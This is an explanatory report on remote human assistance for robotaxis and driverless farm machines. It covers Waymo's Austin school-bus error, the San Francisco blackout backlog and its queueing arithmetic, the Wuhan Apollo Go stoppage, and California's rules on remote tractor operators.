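The car was doing the right thing before the answer arrived, regardless of what its software had concluded about the lights. Its request passed the decision to a remote assistant more than 1,000 miles away who had just begun to look at the street.

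*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists what has to go right when a car meets something its training hasn't prepared it for. The software has to recognise the problem and reduce the danger, then call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled person has to be available, understand the situation, and either have the authority to act or pass the case to someone who does. In Austin, the car stopped, the connection worked and an agent replied, but the agent apparently failed to understand the scene.

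That step is difficult to do well quickly. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer fast. Most of the questions they receive probably have harmless answers, and the experiments on rare road hazards suggest that people are more likely to miss a danger when dangers are uncommon. The company does train agents on recordings of real events, coaches them monthly and makes them requalify every six months. If an agent makes a mistake, it immediately withdraws their certification until they have had more training.

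A remote operator had made a similar mistake about a signal two years earlier. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* recounts that in January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light after the operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

### Forty wrong answers a week

Even careful agents will make mistakes if they answer enough questions. Suppose Waymo's agents answer one request for every 100 miles the fleet drives and get one answer in 1,000 wrong. These rates are invented, but the weekly mileage is Waymo's:

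4,000,000 miles ÷ 100 = 40,000 answers a week

40,000 answers ÷ 1,000 = 40 wrong answers a week

That is almost six wrong answers a day from people who are right 99.9 percent of the time. Most would do no harm. An agent might overlook a bag on the back seat, keep a car waiting for no reason, or suggest a path that the software rejects. If one wrong answer in 20 led a car to break a traffic rule, there would be two such cases a week.

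The result depends heavily on the two invented rates.

| Miles per answered request | Wrong answers a week at 1 in 1,000 | Wrong answers a week at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 40 |
| 100 | 40 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4 |

Waymo's staffing gives a rough check on the first rate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so 40,000 answers would come to between three and four an hour for each agent. At 30 seconds each, they would take less than two minutes of every hour. Waymo presumably doesn't need 70 people on duty for that alone. Some agents deal with crashes and other long cases, some may open requests that the car resolves first, and the company needs spare capacity for events like the San Francisco blackout. The agents may also answer requests much more often than once per 100 miles. At one per 10 miles, each agent would still be busy for only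 17 minutes an hour.

If Waymo had 20,000 cars and each drove as far as its cars did in February, the fleet would cover about 27 million miles a week. At the original rates of answered requests per mile and wrong answers per answered request, the 40 wrong answers would become about 267. To keep them at 40, Waymo would have to cut either rate by 85 percent.

Waymo says improvements to its software have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, and it expects that number to keep falling. If it does, wrong answers could rise more slowly than mileage. But if the software learns to handle the easy questions first, the remaining ones will be harder, and agents may get a larger share of them wrong.

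### The figures Waymo withholds

Markey asked Waymo how often its cars request help, per mile or per trip, and how often the person's input changes the car's plan. Waymo has detailed figures, broken down by city and time of day, but declined to release them. It also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, its operating manuals, and its logs of incidents in which remote assistance played a part. Since Waymo grades agents on correctness, it should have an estimate of how often they are wrong, but its letter doesn't include one. Outsiders therefore have no real figures to substitute for the two invented rates in the example.

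The other six companies also withheld their intervention rates, which Markey considers essential for judging how autonomous the cars are. He has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Waymo says the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software performs, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a good reason not to judge Waymo by the raw number, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of requests that agents answer. Waymo also says disclosure would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and expansion plans, and could endanger national security.

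Missy Cummings, whose drone experiments appear earlier, is now an engineering professor at George Mason University. She told Wired that companies have an incentive to keep their remote assistance operations secret, according to Futurism's *Assuming Control*. Waymo is more open about crashes than some rivals, since it doesn't ask NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, which Tesla did until May 2026. But those descriptions leave out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and the public learned of the wrong answer in Austin through the NTSB.

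Waymo's explanation also partly supports Cummings. If competitors could judge from the request rate how far the engineering has progressed, so could the public. Waymo could instead give the figures to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish a summary. Waymo may not object to this, because it told Markey that it objected to putting the information in a letter that might become public without legal protection.

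Markey also criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that the agents provide guidance and don't drive, then disclosed that some of them were in the Philippines. Markey objected that having people overseas influence American vehicles was a safety issue. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports that he mentioned delayed information, unfamiliarity with US roads and cybersecurity. In its letter about two weeks later, Waymo replied that its overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences, learn the road rules where the cars operate, and leave the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

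The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so the case is weak evidence against overseas staff in particular. The newsletter Changing Lanes does not consider remote assistance itself a scandal, but it agrees with Markey that location matters, because oversight and accountability are harder when the agent is in another country.

### The audit and the crash record

In 2025 Waymo had its remote assistance programme audited by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres, observing training and daily work. They examined whether what the agents did counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo followed the best practice drawn up by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

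The audit is useful evidence that agents receive training and that Waymo describes their job accurately, but a well-trained agent can follow every procedure and still misread a picture. As Waymo describes it, the audit checked policies and practices, not how often agents answered correctly.

Waymo's strongest argument is its crash record. Waymo says that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were involved in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This record covers the cars and the remote assistants together, so it includes the effects of any wrong answers the assistants gave.

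The record can't show how much risk the assistants add or remove. It also covers too few miles to judge the risk of death well, since American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Most of the miles in the record were driven before the release of the software that caused the school-bus problem in autumn 2025. As Koopman argues, experience with older versions may not predict how a new one behaves.

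Waymo's advantage over human drivers is in doubt around school buses. Peña told CBS News that the company was confident its cars did better around them than people do, but Koopman estimates that they do worse. By January 2026, Austin's school district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in the city, or 12 for every 100 cars. It had recorded more than 7,000 by other drivers, which Koopman puts at roughly one for every 100 cars.

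The comparison exaggerates the difference because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. In February, Waymo's vehicles were averaging about 69,000 miles a year each. If private cars in Austin average 12,000, Waymo's violation rate per mile is about twice that of human drivers rather than twelve times. This is a rough estimate based on 24 violations, so it can't establish that Waymo does worse. The rate also mostly reflects the software, since only the 12 January violation has a publicly documented link to a remote assistant's wrong answer.

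A reader of Koopman's article on the investigation asked whether rare failures might be acceptable if the cars greatly reduced deaths and injuries overall. Koopman replied that it would take years to know the overall effect, and that in the meantime the public would judge robotaxis incident by incident. He may be right about the public, but that doesn't answer the reader's question. If the cars do prevent many serious crashes, taking them off the road because of a rare failure could lead to more deaths. But the Austin school district had asked Waymo only to stop operating during the hours when school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

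### Whether an answer is a driving decision

Koopman objects mainly to the word "advice". An agent may have to decide what colour a traffic light is, whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. He judges the agent's role by whether their decisions can hurt someone, even if they don't steer the car.

Waymo says its software is always in charge of the driving. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from doing all of it. An agent who tells the car that a light is green has done part of the driving. Waymo also calls the agent's answer just one additional input, and Koopman responds that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many.

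Waymo's distinction has some merit. If an agent gives a wrong answer, the car can still detect a child who runs out and brake. If a remote driver steers towards a fence, the car can't prevent the crash unless its software can overrule the driver. But the law makes drivers wait at a stopped school bus so that a child's safety doesn't depend on a car braking in time.

Koopman worries that describing the work as harmless advice lets companies use poorly trained, badly paid staff, with nobody answerable for the result. He would rather hold the manufacturer responsible, because its software should not have accepted a bad answer. He strongly opposes mainly blaming the agent, who has a limited view and little time and could become a scapegoat for a badly designed system. In the Austin case, for example, retraining the agent in Novi might keep that person from repeating the mistake, but it wouldn't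 stop the software from accepting the same wrong answer from someone else.

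## When many vehicles ask at once: the San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan stoppage

In the Austin case, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. About three weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send more questions than its assistants could answer promptly, and some of the cars waited at intersections for a reply. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. More assistants would have helped in San Francisco, but perhaps not in Wuhan.

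### An afternoon of dark traffic lights

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week.

Sometimes the software first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross. The car then waits until an assistant has dealt with the request, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. The filing gives this timeline:

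| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back |
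| The next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Traffic signals had been dark for five hours before the backlog, and Waymo took nearly another hour to suspend the service. Its staff later told a city hearing that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips. They had also relied on the power company's overly optimistic estimates of when the lights would come back.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on the 2 March 2026 hearing. The mayor eventually had to contact the company's executives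 himself.

Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge that had delayed replies to the cars. The delay on the hotline made the backlog more dangerous, because the hotline was the city's way to tell Waymo which cars to move first.

People had to go and move the cars that could not continue, and SFCTA counts at least 63 of these manual retrievals. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved, while Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that city responders had moved many but gave no number. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Carroll as saying that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

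### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or nearly two per car on average. The filing does not show that all 829 cars got stuck, since some may have driven through without trouble. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but it appears to confuse stops with cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly describes the same figure as stoppages.

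The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total also includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge, and that only an expert review of each case could show whether the car needed help. The 1,593 stops may therefore overstate the trouble at dark signals. But the total also leaves out shorter blockages, and a car that blocked an intersection for an hour counts only once. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

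More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest ended in a manual retrieval. That fits SFCTA's figure, since 63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. The 96 percent includes any car that drove on after an assistant's reply, so it doesn't show that the cars managed without people.

### How a queue builds up

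The wait for an assistant depends on three things: how many requests arrive per minute, how long each takes to handle, and how many assistants are available. Together they give the utilisation, the share of their time for which the assistants are busy:

utilisation = requests per minute × minutes per request ÷ assistants

For example, if 70 assistants receive 126 requests a minute and spend half a minute on each, 63 of them are busy on average and utilisation is 90 percent.

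Because requests arrive at irregular intervals, some have to wait even when utilisation is below 100 percent. Call centres estimate the chance of this with the Erlang C formula. The average wait is then:

average wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (assistants × (1 − utilisation))

As utilisation approaches 100 percent, the last term approaches zero and the wait grows sharply. This table assumes that requests arrive independently and take 30 seconds on average, with some much shorter and others much longer.

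| Utilisation | Average wait, 1 assistant | Average wait, 10 assistants | Average wait, 70 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 min | 6 s | Under 1 s |
| 90% | 4 min 30 s | 20 s | 1 s |
| 95% | 9 min 30 s | 50 s | 5 s |
| 99% | 49 min 30 s | 4 min 49 s | 39 s |

Sharing one large pool of assistants is far more efficient than giving each assistant a separate group of cars. With 70 separate groups, a car whose assistant was busy would have to wait even if the other 69 assistants were idle. A company with a large pool can keep its staff busy 95 percent of the time and still answer within seconds.

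However, a large pool gives little warning before it is overloaded. With 70 assistants at 90 percent utilisation, the average wait is about one second, so a manager who watches waiting times will see nothing wrong. Yet an 11 percent rise in requests would use up the remaining capacity.

### A backlog that grows by 26 every minute

Above 100 percent, requests arrive faster than people can answer them, so the average wait keeps growing. Suppose all of Waymo's roughly 70 assistants are answering requests from San Francisco, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer about 140 a minute. If each of the 829 cars sends a request every five minutes, about 166 arrive per minute, and the backlog grows by about 26 every minute. After ten minutes, about 260 requests are waiting, and a new one waits almost two minutes.

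This growth can't continue for long, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request about the next intersection. If each car drives for five minutes after every reply, the queue levels off at about 60 cars, with an average wait of 25 seconds. That assumes the assistants spend half a minute on each request. If they need one minute, the average wait levels off at almost six minutes, and if they need two minutes, it levels off at nearly 17 minutes.

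Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent, but the number of crossings suggests that volume alone may not explain the backlog. If the cars had crossed half of the 7,000 dark signals in the 55 minutes before the suspension and requested confirmation at every one, they would have sent about 64 requests a minute. Seventy assistants could handle that rate if each request took no more than 66 seconds.

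So the requests took longer than that, fewer assistants were free, or the cars sent many requests about other things. All three are plausible. At 5 p.m. in late December it was getting dark, and a picture of an unlit intersection full of cars, perhaps with a police officer directing traffic by hand, takes longer to understand than an ordinary one. The assistants also served Waymo's other cities. Stopped cars add to the congestion, which can make the road harder for other cars to navigate and lead to more requests.

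In the days after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested another possibility. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote assistant who answers a request from the fifth car in a line can't get it moving until the first car moves.

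Smith labelled these ideas as speculation, and also speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo later described a backlog, which supports the explanation that the assistants were overloaded, though a poor system for assigning requests could have made the backlog worse.

### Why simultaneous requests need so many more people

A small pool of assistants can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at unrelated times. If 1,600 running cars each send one 30-second request an hour, 13 assistants are busy on average. Chance variation will hardly ever push that number above 25, because cars that need more help than usual are offset by cars that need less.

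The advantage grows with fleet size. If a fleet becomes 100 times as large, average demand also grows 100-fold, but chance variation around that average grows only tenfold, so the company needs proportionally fewer spare staff.

A blackout removes this advantage because it affects many cars for the same reason. If all 1,600 cars sent a request at once, the 25 assistants who had seemed ample would need 32 minutes to answer them, and 70 assistants would need more than 11 minutes. Doubling the fleet doubles the surge, so the company would have to double its reserve.

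Years before the blackout, *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) modelled a remote support centre for driverless vehicles whose requests for help can arrive in batches. The paper examines the trade-off between staffing, the reliability of the support and the safety of the vehicles, and gives a way to calculate how many staff are needed for a chosen standard of service.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) applies an earlier staffing estimate to a hypothetical emergency. Goodall had used the Erlang C formula to calculate that the United States would need about 19,000 remote operators if every vehicle drove itself. If 147,000 vehicles needed a remote operator at the same time, there would be nearly eight vehicles for every operator. A pool large enough for the whole country on a normal day could therefore be far too small for one regional emergency.

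Remote driving needs more people than remote assistance, even without an emergency, because each job lasts much longer. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven freight and found that vehicles had to queue when there were only three remote drivers for every ten vehicles. A remote assistant who spends 30 seconds on a request can serve far more trucks than a remote driver can.

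Companies can prepare for local emergencies by sharing remote staff over a larger area. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a nationwide remote monitoring system modelled on air traffic control. Assistants who normally served Phoenix or Miami could then help during a blackout in San Francisco. Waymo's pool already works a little like this, since its assistants serve several cities. But sharing doesn't help if the cause is national, such as a faulty software update that reaches every car overnight.

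### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context when they reach a dark signal. At the March hearing, product director Chinmay Jain said that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" about dark lights. Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals, so staff can respond sooner.

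This change is sensible for a task the cars could usually handle alone, but it removes a human check. An assistant might have noticed a police officer waving the cross traffic through, or a fire hose across the road. With the blackout mark in place, the car has to recognise such things itself or determine that it still needs to request help at that intersection.

Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising operational problems. It would not say how many assistants it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster in an emergency.

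### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in and around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, to watch fireworks launched from the bridge. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying more than 100,000 people were in the area. The bridge was closed, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic.

More than 30 Waymo cars were stranded in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks began, and later stopped in traffic lanes and helped trap the city's shuttle buses. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and said it had served other large events successfully, including World Cup matches.

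Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that a car without a connection can't get help, and that Waymo has a few dozen assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

The lost connections may have mattered more than the number of assistants. Even three dozen assistants could answer 100 half-minute requests in about a minute and a half. Difficult cases would take much longer, but an assistant can't clear a traffic jam, and some cars stood still for so long that their batteries ran down and tow trucks had to remove them.

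Another cause was how the cars responded to each other. At one corner, a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. The human drivers behind them only gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and they had to overtake it. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that firefighters had seen the same chain reaction elsewhere.

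The evening tested whether Waymo could keep many cars from getting stuck together and clear them quickly if they did, and the company had not improved enough at this. It didn't test the blackout remedy, because the problem was congestion rather than dark signals. A remedy that stops cars from sending one type of question doesn't protect a fleet from other events that leave many cars needing help at once.

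### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Wuhan, a city in central China, was the largest market for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. At about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people began reporting to the police that Apollo Go cars had stopped on the roads and could not move, according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing.

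The police said that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure, and that all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured. Their statement did not include the number of cars. The figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a news video, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A later Chinese article gives a figure of 80 to 100.

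One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. The car had stopped on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

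Other passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One reached customer service in less than 20 seconds, was told there was a network fault and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another pressed the button several times, but the system ended each call, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service by phone. An overloaded help line or a partial network failure could explain these differences.

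### What caused it

Nobody outside Baidu and the authorities knows what the "system failure" was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers, since a fault in the driving software would be less likely to stop so many at once. The messages about network trouble fit this explanation. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost their connection to the cloud, but it gave no source. FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the fix.

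In Lu's account, the car left the main carriageway once the emergency system had responded, so by then it could still drive and probably had some connection. This is consistent with a temporary loss of contact, but also with a fault in the central system that sent the cars a stop command or failed to clear them to continue.

During the San Francisco blackout, the cars and the assistants could reach each other, but each car had to wait its turn. The cars in Wuhan may have lost their connection altogether. If so, all 100 could have been left standing in the road even if Baidu had one operator for every car, because the operators would have had nothing to look at and no way to send a command.

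The danger then depends mainly on where a car stops without help. Zhu said that the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. Smith makes a similar criticism of Waymo's cars and wants the definition of the minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He argues that a vehicle may not deserve to count as level 4 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. A driverless mine truck also stops when it loses its network, but this is much safer because the mine's roads are closed.

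### China stops issuing permits, then resumes

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April, the industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews. China also stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The sources said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to new cities.

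The freeze was less complete than that suggests. Pony AI, a rival of Baidu, expanded its fleet from 1,446 vehicles at the end of March to 1,975 at the end of June, according to *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*, a Vietnamese article in Báo Mới. The company may have put cars with earlier permits into service, or added some abroad.

The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. By early August, people in three outlying districts of Wuhan could order Apollo Go cars again, though users in one district reported long waits without finding a car. In October, the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in the southern city of Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

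Restarting in quieter districts limits the harm from another stoppage. But because the authorities have not published the cause, outsiders can't tell whether the review dealt with it or whether other companies' fleets have the same weakness. An independent account of the failure would have been more useful to those companies than a pause of several months.

### Comparing the remedies

The earlier hypothetical can also show how much each remedy might shorten the queue. The first row assumes 829 cars that each drive for five minutes between requests, and 70 assistants who need one minute per request. Each other row changes one of these figures.

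| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 5 min 50 s |
| Cars drive twice as long between requests | 51 s |
| Assistants answer twice as fast | 25 s |
| Twice as many assistants | Under 10 s |
| Half as many cars | Under 10 s |

Each of the four changes helps a great deal because the system is only moderately overloaded. If demand were ten times capacity, halving or doubling one figure would still leave long waits.

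Sending fewer requests is the cheapest remedy, and it works immediately for problems the company has foreseen. Waymo went beyond what the table lists and tried to eliminate requests about dark traffic signals altogether. Answering faster is another option, but assistants who hurry make more mistakes, and the Austin case shows what a single wrong answer can lead to.

Doubling the assistants means either paying people to wait for an emergency or calling them in when one begins. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the San Francisco hearing, urged Waymo to make sure it could bring in a much larger workforce. In December, Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge began, so a reserve assistant who needed an hour to reach a desk would have arrived too late. Waymo says more than 100 specialists are available at all hours for its most serious incidents, but doesn't say how many of them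 could answer a car's request.

In this example, limiting the fleet works as well as doubling the staff and requires no hiring. The company could cap the number of cars in each district, or start withdrawing them at the first sign of a widespread problem. If Waymo had suspended new trips at 3 p.m., when it was already bringing some cars back, far fewer would have been on the road when the requests surged. The same policy would strand customers and lose fares on days when the power came back within the hour. A company can withdraw its cars only while they can still move, so it has to decide before it knows how serious the problem will be.

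Triage, or helping the most urgent cases first, can prevent the most harmful waits, though it doesn't shorten the average one. With 260 requests in the hypothetical queue, a car blocking an ambulance would wait almost two minutes if the assistants answered in order of arrival, but less than a second if it went to the front. The difficulty is identifying that car. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that uses short messages from the vehicles to work out which ones probably need an operator and to explain why. Such a system should also recognise a line of stopped cars and put the first one at the front of the queue. It would need information from the city as well, since an ambulance two streets away doesn't appear on any car's camera. The city can't provide that information through a hotline that keeps callers waiting for 53 minutes.

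None of this helps when the connection fails. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) suggests that better remote assistance could spare first responders from having to free stuck vehicles, but only if the assistants are available and can connect to the cars. A draft Chinese safety standard, due to take effect in July 2027, would require the cars to handle by themselves an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

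Some cars will still need someone to come and move them, as 63 did in San Francisco. If ten crews had done all the retrievals and each had taken 40 minutes, including the drive through gridlocked streets, the last car would have waited more than four hours. At the hearing, supervisors discussed whether Waymo could pay workers from companies such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars. That could add many people quickly, but they would need training because taking over a driverless vehicle by hand has its own dangers, as experience at the mines showed.

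Crews also have to be close by before trouble starts. Báo Mới reports that Chinese companies station staff at several points in a city so they can reach a car within minutes. This is expensive for a small service, because a company with ten cars spread across a large city needs almost as many points as one with 500.

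## What the law requires of a remote operator

A law on remote supervision can limit the number of machines per operator, give the operator duties, require qualifications or set a deadline for responding. Lawmakers have mostly chosen duties and qualifications. Among the main rules in California, the European Union, Germany and China, only a Chinese guideline appears to set a ratio of vehicles to remote operators. California's 30-second deadline for vehicles on its roads applies to calls from the emergency services, not to requests from the vehicles. An older, stricter rule allows almost no remote operation on the state's farms.

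### An operator at the controls

Since 1977, California's workplace safety code has required all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, dates the rule's first version to about 1960. The rule allows the operator to be off the vehicle only if a furrow guides the machine and it goes no faster than 2 mph. The operator must then stay within 10 feet of the controls and have a good view of the machine's path and any workers nearby.

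California requires someone on board a driverless mower when it works in an orchard, but not when it cuts grass in a park, because the rule applies only to agriculture. Federal workplace rules have no such requirement.

Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, enforces the rule, but a separate Standards Board has the power to change it. An association of equipment manufacturers asked the board to do so in November 2018. The board refused in May 2019, after Cal/OSHA found too little research on the safety of driverless farm machines. Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors that can drive themselves, also asked for a change in December 2021.

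Monarch wanted the board to allow a driverless tractor once it had completed two trial stages without an accident or close call. The first would last up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board, and the second another 500 hours with a remote operator on site. The company argued that tractor accidents cause about a third of farm deaths, and that a person who isn't on the tractor can't be killed when it rolls over or inhale the pesticide it sprays.

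Regulatory staff disagreed about whether a remote operator might already comply. Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, pointed out that a driverless tractor's controls may not be on the tractor, and that the rule doesn't specify whether someone monitoring it with a laptop or phone is "stationed" at the controls. Berg, writing for Cal/OSHA, thought the rule clearly prohibited employers from running a tractor with nobody at the controls unless they had an exemption, known as a variance. Berg's reading fits the text better. If an operator with a phone could stand anywhere, the rule would not need an exception for one standing within 10 feet.

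Berg also thought there was too little safety evidence. Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation in which its tractors detected people 40,498 times and injured nobody. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, no injuries in 590 hours is compatible with a true rate of one every 200 hours. At that rate, a tractor working 1,000 hours a year would injure five people a year. Monarch had also logged its first 500 trial hours with a trained operator on board, so much of the record probably didn't test remote supervision.

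The board rejected the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022, according to *FWEDA* (2022), a notice from an equipment dealers' association. Several members objected that neither farm in Monarch's trial had a union. David Harrison, who represented a construction union on the board, argued that workers on such farms were the least likely to report a serious hazard. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation wanted a driver on the tractor at all times. Chris Laszcz-Davis, who sided with the petitioners, replied that a remote operator would still have some control, and that the board would learn more by engaging with the technology than by refusing it.

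Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told the board that removing the operator from the tractor "eliminated the hazard altogether", Agri-Pulse reports. That is true of hazards to the driver, but the unions were also worried about people on foot. Berg notes that workers walk beside tractors and trailers when they harvest lettuce or lay irrigation pipes. Driverless tractors could reduce rollover deaths but run over more people, and Monarch's data were too limited to rule that out.

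### What Monarch's remote operator had to do

Cal/OSHA granted Monarch a five-year experimental variance in August 2021. It covered three tractors at two vineyards, with a top speed of 3.1 mph (5 km/h). In the second stage, a remote operator on the site had to have live video available and be able to stop the tractor. The operator had to look at the video whenever the tractor detected an obstacle, and otherwise twice an hour.

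The conditions combined remote assistance with a little remote monitoring. A tractor could travel a mile and a half between the half-hourly checks, so the checks might reveal a dirty camera or a tractor off course but would hardly ever prevent a collision.

Another condition required the operator to react faster than most people could. The tractor had to sound a warning when it detected a person 5 to 10 metres ahead, brake when the person was 2 to 5 metres away, and stop before anyone came within about 2 metres. If it failed to brake, the remote operator had to stop it. At top speed, the tractor covers the 3 metres of the braking zone in about two seconds. Even an operator who gets an alert at 10 metres has less than six seconds to look at the screen, realise that the tractor isn't slowing and stop it. People in the Coventry study took more than twice that long to respond to a stopped car.

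After a worker pressed an emergency button or the tractor braked for an obstacle, the remote operator had to speak to someone beside the tractor before moving it. This rule would protect workers the cameras couldn't see, who are at risk in mines as well as on farms. The operator also needed training in first aid and in freeing a person trapped under the tractor.

Cal/OSHA inspectors visited in February 2022 and found that workers had been moved out of the field during the tests. This kept them safe but defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to find out whether the tractor could avoid them.

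When the board rejected the petition, it told its staff to follow the trial and report on its progress. In November 2025 Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The variance was due to expire in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

### Driverless machines in empty fields

In August 2024, Cal/OSHA issued a memo that let farmers use driverless machines where no workers are exposed to them. The agency reasoned that it has no jurisdiction over a field without employees because such a field isn't a workplace. Gary Thompson of GUSS, which makes driverless orchard sprayers, told Rice Farming that one person in a pickup truck beside the field monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop.

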